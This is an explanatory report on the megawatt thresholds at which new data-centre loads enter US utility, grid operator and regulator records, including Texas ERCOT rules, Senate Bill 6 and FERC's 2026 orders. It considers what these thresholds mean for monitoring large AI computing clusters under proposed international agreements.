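# Load-size thresholds for visibility in utility and grid operator records

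## How a new electricity load enters the records

Electric utilities and regional grid operators keep records of their customers, and the amount of detail depends mostly on how much power a customer needs. A shop usually appears only as an account with the local power company. For a data centre that needs 100 megawatts (MW; one megawatt is a million watts), engineers carry out studies, the customer signs a connection agreement, and the data centre is added to the computer model that engineers use to run the regional network. Thresholds between these two sizes, usually set in megawatts, determine when a new customer must go through a study, join a register or make a filing.

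People who work on AI policy are interested in these thresholds. Developers train and run large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips, which draw a great deal of power, and some proposals for international agreements on AI would use electricity data to look for undeclared clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements and found that five included power monitoring.

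The size at which an undeclared AI cluster would show up in grid records depends on who keeps the records. The local utility has an account for nearly any cluster that buys its power from the grid. The regional operator may have no separate entry for the cluster until it reaches somewhere between 10 and 80 MW, judging by the three US operators that had a formal process for large customers in early 2026. There may be no public record of the cluster at all.

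### From request to first power

The transmission system carries power across a region at high voltage. Transformers at substations lower the voltage, and the distribution system then delivers the power to customers over feeders, which are medium-voltage lines that can each carry about 10 to 35 MW. A customer's own equipment connects to the network at the point of interconnection, which for a large site is normally a substation. The industry uses the word *load* for both the customer and the amount of power it draws.

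Different companies may own the distribution and transmission systems. A distribution utility delivers power to customers and holds their accounts and meters. A transmission owner owns the high-voltage lines. In much of the United States, a grid operator runs the high-voltage network for a whole region. ERCOT does this in most of Texas, and PJM does it in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. Much of the Southeast and of the West outside California has no such operator, so utilities run the network themselves.

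The voltage that separates distribution from transmission varies by utility. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, gives the example of California, where distribution ends at 60 kilovolts for Pacific Gas & Electric, 69 for San Diego Gas & Electric and 115 for Southern California Edison. A 66-kilovolt line would therefore count as distribution for Edison but normally as transmission for Pacific Gas & Electric, in which case the state's grid operator would plan and run it.

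A data centre might expect a peak demand of 30 MW. Most thresholds use peak demand, which is the highest rate at which a site draws power.

The first record of a new load is usually the customer's inquiry to the utility. Dominion Energy serves much of Virginia's data centre industry, and its customer guide, *Data Center Requests*, lists what a customer submits at the outset: a site plan, a load letter stating how much power it wants, and a schedule for ramping up its demand. CPS Energy, San Antonio's city-owned utility, starts with a technical specification form, according to its *Large load customer growth*. *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, an overview from the energy research nonprofit RMI, explains that a formal request generally gives the location, size in megawatts, voltage and desired service date. The utility therefore has these details and the applicant's name before construction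 begins.

The next step is to choose the connection voltage, and the 30 MW site falls between two rules of thumb. According to RMI, loads usually move up to the transmission system at about 20 MW. Dominion Energy can often connect data centres smaller than 50 MW to existing distribution lines, and expects to extend a transmission line and build a substation only for larger ones. In practice, the choice depends on distance, cost and spare capacity. It also determines who studies the connection, and therefore who holds records on the site.

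Grid operators can also learn of smaller loads on the distribution system. In the region of MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest, Kahrl and Frick expect that the distribution utility and the transmission owner would probably both need to study a 10 MW load at distribution voltage and coordinate the results with MISO. The need for this depends on how much spare capacity the local network has.

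An interconnection study determines whether the network can serve the new load and what must be built first. RMI describes three rounds, each more detailed and often requiring more money from the customer. A feasibility study gives rough costs and dates. A system impact study then simulates how power would flow through the network with the new load, typically at summer peak, at winter peak and in light spring hours, to find any breach of the reliability standards. Finally, a facilities study turns the necessary upgrades into a construction plan. The engineers need to know how many megawatts the site will draw at which substation, how fast its demand can swing, and how a sudden disconnection would affect everyone else on the network, but they don't need to know what the servers compute.

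If the customer still wants to go ahead, it signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the technical requirements and who pays for what, and it often posts financial security. Construction follows and is usually the slowest part. Kahrl and Frick cite one transmission company in the upper Midwest that allows 6 to 18 months for planning and study, and 18 to 60 months for any construction that involves extending a line. For sites under 50 MW, Dominion Energy gives a timeline of one to two years from first conversation to completion. A load can therefore appear in the records years before it starts drawing power.

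ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection* (2022), a draft flow chart from the early months of the Texas operator's first process for such customers, shows the steps between signature and first power. ERCOT has since replaced the study procedure, but the order of the later steps is instructive. After signature, planners add the load to the cases they use to study future years. The transmission company submits a change to the network model, the working map of lines, substations and loads that control-room software depends on. Metering follows, then a request to energise, and ERCOT verifies the model, the live data feed and the registration before it counts the load as in service. *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections*, an outline of good practice for utilities and regulators, adds a stage after connection for monitoring and compliance.

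A count of data centres based on these files would include sites that will never exist. Customers often make several requests for one project, to the same utility or to different ones, and Kahrl and Frick report that utilities often find the duplicates difficult to spot. The megawatts requested can also exceed a site's actual load, because a request states the peak the customer eventually wants and the site grows into it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in its catalogue of 99 AI data centres that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

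### Who can read which record

It helps to sort all this paper by who can see it.

| Level | What it usually holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Utility record | Account name, service address, metered use, peak demand, start date; often a rate class or kind of business | The distribution utility, and regulators where the law gives them access |
| Operator record | Place in the network, requested MW, voltage, planned date; sometimes the applicant's name and the type of load | The grid operator or regulator, and the utilities involved |
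| Public record | Totals for a region; for some sites, a filing with a name and a size | Anyone |

The utility record is by far the most complete, and for most of the industry's history it was the only one. ESIG (2026), an association of power system specialists that argues for wider coordination, notes that utilities used to handle every load connection themselves, whatever its size. Power plants had long gone through formal studies under federal rules, but loads had not. When Kahrl and Frick wrote, they found only three regional operators with an interconnection process for large loads: ERCOT, NYISO in New York, and SPP in part of the central United States.

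That history explains why the grid operator lacks the customer information that its member utilities have, which is a problem for anyone starting a search at the regional level. A small cluster may appear in the operator's data only as part of a substation's total demand. Kahrl and Frick suggest that operators could ask their members for more information, and point to a voluntary survey on long-term load forecasts that MISO sent out in September 2025.

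Operators that hold details on a site generally do not make them public. In the part of its Planning Guide on large loads, ERCOT (2026) classes customer-specific information from utilities as protected and restricts the email list for discussing these projects to its own staff and those of the utilities concerned. ERCOT does publish monthly statistics on its queue of requests. According to Kahrl and Frick, most transmission owners and distribution utilities publish no data on load queues.

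The applicant may be a property developer who will lease the building to somebody else. Under the 2026 rules, one route for having a Texas project's earlier studies recognised requires the applicant to swear that it is the end user or, if it is a developer, that it has a binding contract with one. ERCOT may ask for the supporting papers until April 2027. For a monitoring scheme meant to identify who runs the chips, every applicant would need to state whether it is the end user and, if not, name the tenant.

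### What a threshold consists of

The thresholds that decide whether a site appears in records beyond the utility's own exist for reasons of reliability and cost. ERCOT says its large-load rules are meant to identify the limits of the system and the equipment a new load needs, keep connections orderly, check compliance with reliability standards, and gather good data for planning. Finding undeclared computers is not among the listed aims. On cost, utilities and their regulators worry about building lines and power stations for a customer that then uses less power than it requested, or closes soon after opening, leaving other customers to pay for them.

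Kahrl and Frick argue that a threshold should in principle be based on studies or engineering judgement about the size, voltage and location at which loads begin to affect the system significantly. If so, the right threshold depends on the local grid and has no particular relation to the amount of computing relevant to an AI agreement. "Large load" also has no single meaning, because each rule sets its own threshold.

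A threshold can have up to four parts. One is size, which varies widely. Portland General Electric, a utility in Oregon, starts its large-load study at 1 MW, while ERCOT's process begins at 75 MW.

Some thresholds depend on the voltage at which the load connects. NYISO's process applies above 10 MW for a load that connects at 115 kilovolts or more, but only from 80 MW for one that connects at a lower voltage. SPP's threshold is higher for higher voltages, at 50 MW above 69 kilovolts and 10 MW at or below it. The 30 MW data centre would therefore trigger NYISO's process but not SPP's on a 138-kilovolt line, and SPP's but not NYISO's on a 34.5-kilovolt line. On either line, it would trigger Portland General Electric's process but not ERCOT's.

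Some rules are also based on the type of use. Entergy Arkansas, for example, has a separate service for large customers with a "high load density" and must file annual reports on it. Many interconnection thresholds are not based on use, so a steel mill and a data centre of the same size count the same. Size alone is a poor clue to the type of use. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a steady 10 MW load is visible to the utility, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cryptocurrency mines and large hospital campuses can look much the same on a meter. A field for type of use on the application would remove much of that ambiguity, at least for customers who answer truthfully.

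The last part is the aggregation rule, which determines which buildings or connections count as one load. Three 30 MW buildings on one campus total 90 MW, which is above the Texas threshold, but each would fall below it if the rule counted every connection separately. When an existing facility expands, ERCOT looks at its combined peak demand and applies its process if the increase is 75 MW or more. For monitoring, the wording of the aggregation rule can matter as much as the megawatt figure, and a rule that adds up sites under common ownership would catch more loads than one that only adds up loads within a single site.

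### From chips to megawatts

Grid rules use megawatts, but AI proposals often use chip counts. The common reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a data centre processor introduced in 2022. An *H100-equivalent* is a quantity of chips of any type with the same computing power as one H100. Koopmanschap and Barten use a convenient conversion of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, counting only the servers.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, 30 percent more than the round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip implies. Most of the gap is the difference between rated and measured power. H100s come in servers of eight, and NVIDIA's datasheet lists a maximum of about 10.2 kilowatts per server, or 127.5 MW for the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 chips. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements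 of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, metered an eight-chip server while it trained an image classifier and a 13-billion-parameter language model. The highest draw they saw was about 8.4 kilowatts, even with the chips close to full use. At that rate, 10,000 chips need 10.5 MW and 100,000 need 105 MW. Measurements from one server training two kinds of model don't settle the question for every cluster, but they support 1 kilowatt per chip as a rough estimate.

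A utility's meter measures the whole site, though, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts total facility power at around 1.3 times the power of the computing equipment, which brings the total for 10,000 H100s to about 13 MW. In a separate analysis of chip sales, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips alone by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and everything else. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so this method gives 17.5 MW. The table applies both methods to four thresholds. The 20 MW threshold comes from an October 2025 federal proposal described by FERC, the US energy regulator.

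| Threshold | Where it applies | H100s, servers only | H100s, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | Portland General Electric | 1,000 | 570–770 |
| 10 MW | NYISO at high voltage, SPP at low voltage | 10,000 | 5,700–7,700 |
| 20 MW | Federal proposal, October 2025 | 20,000 | 11,400–15,400 |
| 75 MW | ERCOT | 75,000 | 43,000–58,000 |

Under one of the draft agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, monitoring would begin at 16 H100s, or two servers. These draw about 20 kilowatts, a fiftieth of the lowest threshold in the table.

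The chip counts in the table are also going out of date, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts this improvement at roughly 40 percent a year; Scher and Thiergart use about 60 percent. After three years, a site just under a fixed 75 MW threshold could hold 2.7 times as much computing at the slower rate and 4.1 times as much at the faster rate. The power estimate of 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents is therefore already too high for a cluster of recent chips.

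The largest computing power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI, and grid operators will not overlook sites of that size. But a fixed amount of computing needs fewer megawatts every year, so a threshold meant to capture it would have to fall by 29 to 38 percent annually. A threshold of 10 MW today would have to drop to 3.6 MW or less in three years. Lowering the threshold would also bring in more hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses.

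## The Texas rules for loads of 75 megawatts and more

A 75 MW threshold appears in ERCOT's rules, a 2025 state law and a regulation that the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's electricity regulator, adopted in September 2026. ERCOT's rules and the law measure a site slightly differently. The difference doesn't affect a new 80 MW data centre. For an existing site that grows past 75 MW, the law is fairly clear about whether the site meets the threshold, but ERCOT's rules can be unclear.

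### How Texas arrived at 75 MW

ERCOT set up its first central process for large loads on 25 March 2022, when cryptocurrency miners and others were asking to connect sooner than its regular planning studies could account for them. That day it issued a notice, *Interim Large Load Interconnection Process* (2022), asking transmission companies to send it a study of each applicable load, done to an existing national reliability standard. According to a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods, *Crypto-Miners, Large Loads Subject to New Interim Interconnection Process in ERCOT* (2022), the process applied to new loads that would reach 75 MW within two years, did not share a site with a generator, and had not gone through a completed ERCOT planning study.

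The threshold for loads beside generators was lower, but the exact figure is less certain. ERCOT's *Definition of Large Flexible Load* (2022), a draft from that August, gives 20 MW for a load that shares a site with a generator and 75 MW for one that stands alone. However, the draft defines a class of flexible customers, not the scope of the interim process. In a presentation on grid disturbances, ERCOT (2025) described the loads in the interim process simply as larger than 25 MW. The process evidently included some loads well below 75 MW, and 20 MW is the most likely threshold for those beside generators. The current definition of a large load uses 75 MW for both kinds.

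The interim process ended on 14 December 2025. According to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025), ERCOT worked with the industry on a replacement during 2024, and the commission approved two linked revisions in May 2025. PGRR115 created Section 9 of the Planning Guide, which contains the study process. NPRR1234 changed the Protocols, ERCOT's main rulebook, and, according to ERCOT's *Summary of Nodal Protocol Revisions* (2025), introduced the 75 MW definition.

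The full title of NPRR1234 also includes "Modeling Standards for Loads 25 MW or Greater", which govern how a load appears in the network model. Going by the title, a 30 MW data centre comes under these standards but not under the study process. The 25 MW threshold could be more useful than the 75 MW one for a search that starts from ERCOT's data. It corresponds to roughly 14,000 to 19,000 H100s for a whole site, a third of the number at 75 MW. But a load's entry in a network model may contain little more than its location and size, and it need not identify the customer.

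Senate Bill 6 became law in June 2025. The House version of the bill, published by the Texas Legislature, requires the commission to set standards for connecting large customers, with a threshold of 75 MW unless the commission decides that a lower one is necessary. The commission could therefore lower the threshold without a new law, but it would have to justify the change by the bill's purposes, which are to support business development, limit the risk of building lines that go unused, and keep the system reliable. A monitoring scheme that needed a lower threshold for other reasons would probably require its own legislation. Another clause requires the commission to set criteria for including forecast large loads "of any peak demand" in ERCOT's planning models, so planning data could also cover sites smaller than 75 MW.

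The commission adopted rule 25.194, which contains its main standards, on 18 September 2026. DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee from its March proposal and extended the deadlines for reaching first power. The commission kept the disclosure duties. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that a standard connection contract proposed by commission staff in November requires the disclosures listed in paragraph (f)(1) of the rule, including data on water and energy use.

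### Which sites count

ERCOT's *Section 2* (2024), the definitions chapter of the Protocols, defines a large load as "One or more Facilities at a single site" with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW. The facilities must be behind "one or more common" points of interconnection or service delivery points. The definition does not depend on the type of use or the connection voltage. A 75 MW load on the distribution system therefore counts, but under the study rules in force until July 2026, its study covered only effects on the transmission system.

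The words "single site" and "common" determine which loads are added together. The three 30 MW buildings in the earlier example clearly count as one load if they share a substation. If each has its own service point, the answer is less clear, because the definition does not specify what makes several points "common" or how close buildings must be to form one site. A monitoring rule could avoid this ambiguity by adding up the loads of all buildings under common ownership or control within a stated distance, regardless of how they are connected.

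Under Section 9.2.1 of the Planning Guide, any one of three triggers brings a request into an ERCOT interconnection process:

- The request is for a new large load.
- A change to an existing facility raises its combined peak demand by 75 MW or more.
- An existing large load moves or adds a connection point, and the new point is on a different electrical bus and a different circuit. (A bus is the set of conductors in a substation where lines and transformers meet.)

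The table applies these triggers, and the test in the House version of Senate Bill 6, to four sites.

| Site | ERCOT's triggers | Senate Bill 6, House version |
|---|---|---|
| New, 80 MW | Met | Covered |
| New, 70 MW | Not met | Not covered, unless the commission lowers the threshold |
| Growing from 60 to 90 MW | Unclear | Covered |
| Growing from 80 to 150 MW | Not met, unless the connection changes | Covered |

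The new 80 MW site is a new large load, so it needs an ERCOT study, but it's unclear when that will happen. In July 2026, ERCOT replaced its individual studies with one joint study, Batch Zero, which is open only to projects that had reached certain stages by that month. Other large loads cannot get permission to draw power until a future process has evaluated them. ERCOT had not yet written that process into the Planning Guide in July, so a request made today has no study to join. It's also less clear what the utility must send to ERCOT in the meantime, since the current steps for submitting project data are written for Batch Zero.

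The new 70 MW site is well above the 25 MW modelling level but meets none of the triggers, so ERCOT would not get the disclosures that come with a large-load application. A site of that size could hold 40,000 or more H100s.

It is unclear whether the site that grows from 60 to 90 MW needs an ERCOT study. The second trigger doesn't apply because the site adds only 30 MW, and the third doesn't apply because the site wasn't already a large load. The first applies if "a new Large Load" means any load that newly meets the definition, but not if it means only a newly built one. Both readings are reasonable. The bill avoids this problem because its threshold applies to the total load at a single site after a new or expanded connection, which here is 90 MW.

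The fourth site is a large load before and after it expands. It adds 70 MW, which is below the second trigger, and it is not new in either sense. Unless it changes its connection, the triggers do not require a study, even though the expansion is nearly as big as the first site's whole demand. ERCOT might still learn of the expansion if the site has been through the process and so has a *load commissioning plan*, a schedule of dates and peak demand as the site grows. If the utility or transmission company finds that the site has exceeded the limit in the plan, it must notify ERCOT. An older site may not have a plan. Testing the total after expansion, as the bill does, would settle both this case and the previous one.

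The two texts also differ at exactly 75 MW. ERCOT's definition includes a 75 MW site as a large load, but under the House text the total must "exceed" the threshold. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt, 2026), a lawyer's summary, gives the law's scope as new loads of 75 MW or greater. The difference will affect few sites, but anyone who merges data collected under the two rules should check which test applied.

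### What the applicant must disclose

Since July 2026, Section 9.7 of the Planning Guide has required the customer behind a large load to give its utility or transmission company the following:

- any substantially similar request it is pursuing elsewhere in Texas, if approval of that request would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one;
- its plans and progress on site studies, such as surveys of soil, water, wastewater and gas;
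- its plans and progress on discretionary state and local approvals, such as water, air and backup-generator permits;
- the quarter and year of each step in its demand, in megawatts and in the measures of reactive power that engineers use to manage voltage;
- whether it plans to have backup generators and, as far as it knows, their number, capacity, fuel, operating limits and starting speed;
- how it plans to buy power, and whether generators on the site will supply it.

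Each of the first three must come with a notarised statement that the information is complete and accurate. The Batch Zero rules also require evidence of a right to the land, and technical data on how the load behaves when voltage or frequency changes.

The first item should help utilities spot duplicate requests, which they struggle to do. The customer must give the other request's location, peak demand, timing, utility and ERCOT number, if it has one. A change counts as material if it delays full demand by a year or more, alters the requested demand by 20 percent or more, or moves the connection point. The customer may anonymise competitively sensitive details, but ERCOT can demand them if its analysis requires them. The duty covers only requests in Texas, so a developer that is also considering a site in Oklahoma need not mention it. A wider register could close that gap by giving each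 project one number for use in every state.

The backup-generator item in Section 9.7 has no minimum size, so it goes further than the duty in Senate Bill 6, which the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) described as covering backup plant able to serve at least half of a site's demand. This may be the most helpful item on the list for telling data centres from factories, because a site with enough backup to carry its full demand is more likely to be a data centre than a smelter. A hospital campus might also have plenty of backup, however.

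The list does not cover the number of chips, their type or what they compute. Under a market notice from ERCOT (2025), all new *large electronic loads*, which include data centres and cryptocurrency mines, must also complete a survey and supply a model of how the site responds to disturbances before they can connect. An engineer can tell from this model that a site is full of power electronics, but probably not whether the machines train AI models, serve web pages or mine bitcoin.

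ERCOT has had to go back to utilities to find out what kinds of loads it was connecting. In March 2025, an ERCOT engineer wrote that the operator had approved about 6,300 MW of large load to draw power and had worked with utilities to confirm the type of load at each facility (Gravois, 2025). Most of it was cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres. Fields for the type of use and the tenant would be a small addition to a form that already covers the soil survey.

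Texas already has one register based on what the electricity is used for. Senate Bill 1929, a 2023 law, requires cryptocurrency mines above 75 MW to register with the commission if their demand can be interrupted. Mines and AI clusters are electrically similar, so a similar register could cover AI sites, with a lower threshold and no requirement that their demand be interruptible.

### Who may see the file

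The customer gives most of this information to its utility or transmission company, which forwards what the process requires to ERCOT. The House text of Senate Bill 6 also gives ERCOT access to any information the utility has collected, so that ERCOT can check compliance with transmission planning standards. In principle, ERCOT's record for a site above 75 MW can therefore be nearly as complete as the utility's file on the application.

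The information is still not a public record, because ERCOT treats customer-specific data as protected. The utility may not sell what it learns about a customer's similar requests, or share it with anyone except ERCOT and the commission. The House text also exempts from the state's public information law the customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains, so a journalist or researcher could not get it through a records request.

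The confidentiality chapter of the April 2025 Protocols (ERCOT, 2025) covers disclosure of protected information to the state commission and to federal regulators of energy and commodity markets, and the expiry of protected status. A body that monitors an AI agreement would see roughly what the public sees unless it was added to that list of recipients or reached an agreement with a regulator already on it. This would require a legal change, but no new meters or studies.

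### Batch Zero and the audit

Until mid-2026, transmission companies studied each large load separately. Each new project changed the assumptions behind the studies of neighbouring projects, and officials quoted by Utility Dive called the work "lengthy and repetitive". The commission approved a replacement in June. Under the revision described in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), ERCOT studies all eligible projects of 75 MW or more together in one model of the whole system.

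Batch Zero sorts projects into three groups. *Base load* consists of sites that already draw power and projects that have valid studies, financial security, land and, depending on the route, a construction contract or orders for equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive. ERCOT puts these into the model and does not study their demand again. *Studied load* is less advanced. Its developers must have at least an option to buy or lease the land and must post security of $50,000 per MW, or $4 million for an 80 MW site. ERCOT then works out how much of their demand the grid can serve in each year from 2028 to 2032. The third group is all other projects, which ERCOT leaves out.

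The allocation rules affect how the records should be read. For a standard request of 100 MW or less, ERCOT allocates either at least 90 percent of the requested demand or nothing. An 80 MW site would get at least 72 MW in a given year, or zero if the grid could serve only 60. The operator's file on a site may contain a requested peak, an allocated peak for each year and, once the site is running, its measured draw. Only the measured draw is evidence that machines are running. A monitoring body should ask for all three and keep them in separate columns.

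The Planning Guide schedules the Batch Zero report for 9 April 2027, but ERCOT paused Batch Zero on 3 August 2026, the day Governor Greg Abbott directed it and the commission to carry out a "comprehensive verification and audit" of every data centre in the connection process (quoted in Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026, *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals*). ERCOT also paused approvals for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more to start drawing power. In September, Abbott halted environmental permits for data centres. The state resumed issuing those permits in mid-November, and some news stories reported this as the end of the whole freeze. As of 28 November, however, National Law Review had identified no public notice that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections.

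The queue was very large when the audit began. In August it reportedly held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centres, with a combined demand of over 474 gigawatts (GW; one gigawatt is 1,000 MW). The highest demand recorded on the Texas grid is a little over 90 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

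ERCOT's provisional sorting in September supports Gleeson.

| Batch Zero group | Projects | Demand (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Base load | 204 | 66.4 |
| Studied load | 158 | 127.9 |
| Excluded | 373 | 302.2 |

About half of the sorted projects, with 61 percent of the demand, did not qualify. These figures are hard to reconcile with those for August, because the sorting covers fewer than half as many projects but slightly more demand (496.5 GW). The two counts may have different dates or inclusion rules. Until ERCOT explains the difference, neither is a good basis for estimating how many data centres Texas will have.

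### From a duty to a record

A rule's text is good evidence of what a customer or utility has to report, but weaker evidence that ERCOT has accurate records on a particular site. The Planning Guide gives some reasons for caution.

One is age, because sites that first drew power before 25 March 2022 predate the interim process, and Batch Zero accepts them as base load without a new study. ERCOT takes their demand from responses to its annual request for information or, if there are none, from its standard planning models. It could therefore have little information about an old data centre that has replaced its servers with AI chips, even if the site is well above 75 MW. A one-time declaration by all existing large loads would bring their records up to the standard of those for new loads.

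Some duties also depend on someone noticing a problem. For example, a utility must tell ERCOT that a site has exceeded its planned limit only if the utility identifies the breach. Metering makes this fairly likely, because the Protocols require meters that record energy use at regular intervals for customers with a peak demand above 700 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the large-load threshold. Utilities also supply ERCOT with consumption data for individual service points, so ERCOT may have a usage history for a 5 MW site that it has never studied. The history would show how much power the site drew and when, but not what the site was for.

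Accuracy also depends on checks. Between July 2026 and April 2027, ERCOT may inspect whether sites are as ready as their developers have sworn, and it must remove a project from Batch Zero if it determines that a sworn statement is materially false. The contract that commission staff proposed in November would let ERCOT and the staff carry out audits and verification. If the commission adopts it, checking could become permanent. Comments on the draft are due by 14 December.

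ERCOT must report to the commission by 10 December on which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero, and the commissioners plan to discuss the findings a week later. The results should give the best measure so far of how reliable the files on large Texas projects are. They will be of little help in estimating how many sites are missing from those files, because the auditors started from the list of projects that had applied. To find sites with no application, they would have to compare the list with another source, such as meter data, satellite images or transformer deliveries.

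## Thresholds set by federal bodies and other US grid operators

Texas could set its own threshold of 75 MW because most of its grid lies outside the rate-setting authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Elsewhere, federal bodies are working on two thresholds. FERC wants regional grid operators to have a clear way of studying new large loads, and has suggested 50 MW as the threshold for "large". The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes US reliability standards, plans to register the companies behind big data centres, also from 50 MW. Both thresholds started at 20 MW, and neither was binding nationally in early December 2026.

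SPP, in part of the central United States, and NYISO, in New York, already have study rules in force for loads as small as 10 MW at certain voltages. PJM appears to have started a register of large loads in October.

### How 20 MW became 50 MW

On 23 October 2025, the Secretary of Energy told FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads, generally those over 20 MW, to the transmission system. The document was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which FERC describes as a "pre-proposal" for asking questions before any rule exists, and the 20 MW threshold has never been binding. The questions included whether operators could finish studies of flexible loads within 60 days and whether large loads should pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need.

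FERC followed up on 18 June 2026 with six orders, one for each regional operator it regulates, rather than a national rule. The operators are PJM, SPP, NYISO, MISO in the Midwest, CAISO in California and ISO New England. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), their regions serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load. The rest includes most of Texas and the parts of the Southeast and West that have no regional operator. Even if all six operators adopted the same threshold, state rules and individual utilities would still decide what enters the records in those areas.

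The order to PJM, FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), contains a preliminary finding that PJM's tariff (the rulebook for its services) appears unjust and unreasonable, partly because it has no definition of a large load. FERC suggested one. A large load would be a customer that:

- is new, and commercial or industrial;
- occupies a single site, behind one or more points of interconnection;
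- has a peak load of 50 MW or more;
- connects to the transmission system at more than 69 kilovolts;
- is not part of a co-location arrangement, in which the load connects on a power plant's side of the plant's own grid connection.

FERC's reasons concern how the network operates and who pays for it. PJM had told FERC that large loads pose particular challenges because of their size, the way they operate and their potential effect on the transmission system. PJM forecast that its peak would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres responsible for 30 GW. AES Ohio, a utility in PJM's region, expected more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak. FERC was also concerned about speculative and duplicate requests, which slow down studies, distort forecasts and can leave other customers paying for unused lines.

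FERC supported the 50 MW figure by citing comments on the Energy Department's proposal. DTE, a Michigan utility, and ITC, a transmission company, each wanted a threshold between 50 and 100 MW. A Nebraska state board and New Mexico's utility commission proposed 50 MW. The Illinois attorney general supported either 20 or 50 MW and wanted other factors, such as voltage, to be considered. So 50 MW is the only figure that all five would accept. But FERC cited these comments as examples, so they may not represent everyone who responded, and FERC does not explain in the order what would be wrong with 20 MW.

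The change is substantial for a search for AI clusters. By the earlier whole-site conversions, 20 MW corresponds to 11,400–15,400 H100s and 50 MW to about 29,000–38,000.

The suggested definition also covers only new customers, so a data centre that already has its connection would not count, even if its owner replaced all the servers with AI chips. FERC wanted to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements. That aim is sensible for a rule about studies and costs, but a register built on the same definition would be incomplete. A separate duty to declare existing sites would fill that gap, and PJM has proposed one.

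The voltage condition requires a connection at more than 69 kilovolts, so it excludes any load on a 69-kilovolt line, whatever its size. Constellation, which owns nuclear power plants, supported having a voltage threshold, and Eolian, an energy developer, suggested setting it between 60 and 100 kilovolts. A register meant to find computing could leave out the voltage condition, as ERCOT's definition of a large load does.

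FERC left PJM's co-located loads out of this order partly because it was already dealing with them in a separate case. Anyone compiling a list of large sites would need to combine records from both sets of rules.

### What FERC wants operators to know about a site

The same order covers the information a grid operator should receive. FERC regulates transmission service, while states regulate retail sales, so the order is written in terms of "eligible customers". These are usually utilities or power suppliers that request transmission service on behalf of a data centre. The grid operator may therefore deal mainly with the supplier and know only what the supplier passes on about the data centre.

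FERC told PJM to justify its tariff or consider adding several requirements. Applicants would have to describe the load's characteristics and disclose any substantially similar requests for the same customer. FERC cited ERCOT's disclosure rule as a precedent, but FERC's wording is not limited to requests within one state. If PJM adopted that wording and enforced it broadly, it could learn about a developer's alternative site in Oklahoma, which the Texas rule does not cover.

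Once the site is running, FERC wants PJM to receive hourly forecasts and telemetry (live measurements sent to the control room). It raised the possibility of phasor measurement units or similar equipment, which can record changes in demand too fast for conventional systems to capture. FERC also suggested equipment that would let PJM disconnect a large load remotely in an emergency.

These measurements could be more useful than the application for working out what a site does. An application gives a planned peak and a date, while telemetry shows when the machines start up and how sharply their demand rises and falls. But FERC proposed the telemetry for reliability and only for sites above the threshold, and the order does not create a way for a body monitoring AI to receive the data.

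FERC gave the operators 60 days to respond, until 17 August. Its order to NYISO, described in Mondaq's *FERC Directs New York Independent System Operator To Revise Tariff*, also allowed a pause of up to 90 days for an operator to work out a proposal with its members. A full 90-day pause would move the deadline to mid-November, which probably explains why the filings arrived almost together.

### The six proposals

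ISO New England filed on 13 November, and PJM, MISO, CAISO and NYISO filed on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that all six operators, including SPP, had filed by 1 December. Most of the operators chose thresholds close to FERC's suggestion, but their rules for counting a site differ. The table covers five of the operators and includes the older SPP and NYISO rules described earlier.

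| Operator | Which loads count | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PJM | 50 MW at one electrical site, with affiliated facilities within one mile counted together | Register reportedly started on 12 October; new study process proposed |
| NYISO, older rule | More than 10 MW at 115 kilovolts or above; 80 MW or more at lower voltages | In force |
| NYISO, new rule | 50 MW at one site or in close proximity | Proposed |
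| SPP | 50 MW above 69 kilovolts; 10 MW at or below 69 kilovolts | In force; further services proposed |
| MISO | More than 50 MW, with a separate class for sites with at least 25 MW of computing equipment | Proposed |
| ISO New England | 50 MW gross peak at one site, above 60 kilovolts | Proposed, to start on 1 June 2027 |

CAISO's proposal is harder to compare with the others. Holland & Knight report that it keeps local utilities in the lead and adds an interim flexible connection option. The most detailed records on a new Californian data centre will therefore probably remain with its utility. A monitoring body would need access to each utility's files, or a rule requiring utilities to send CAISO the customer's name and load type.

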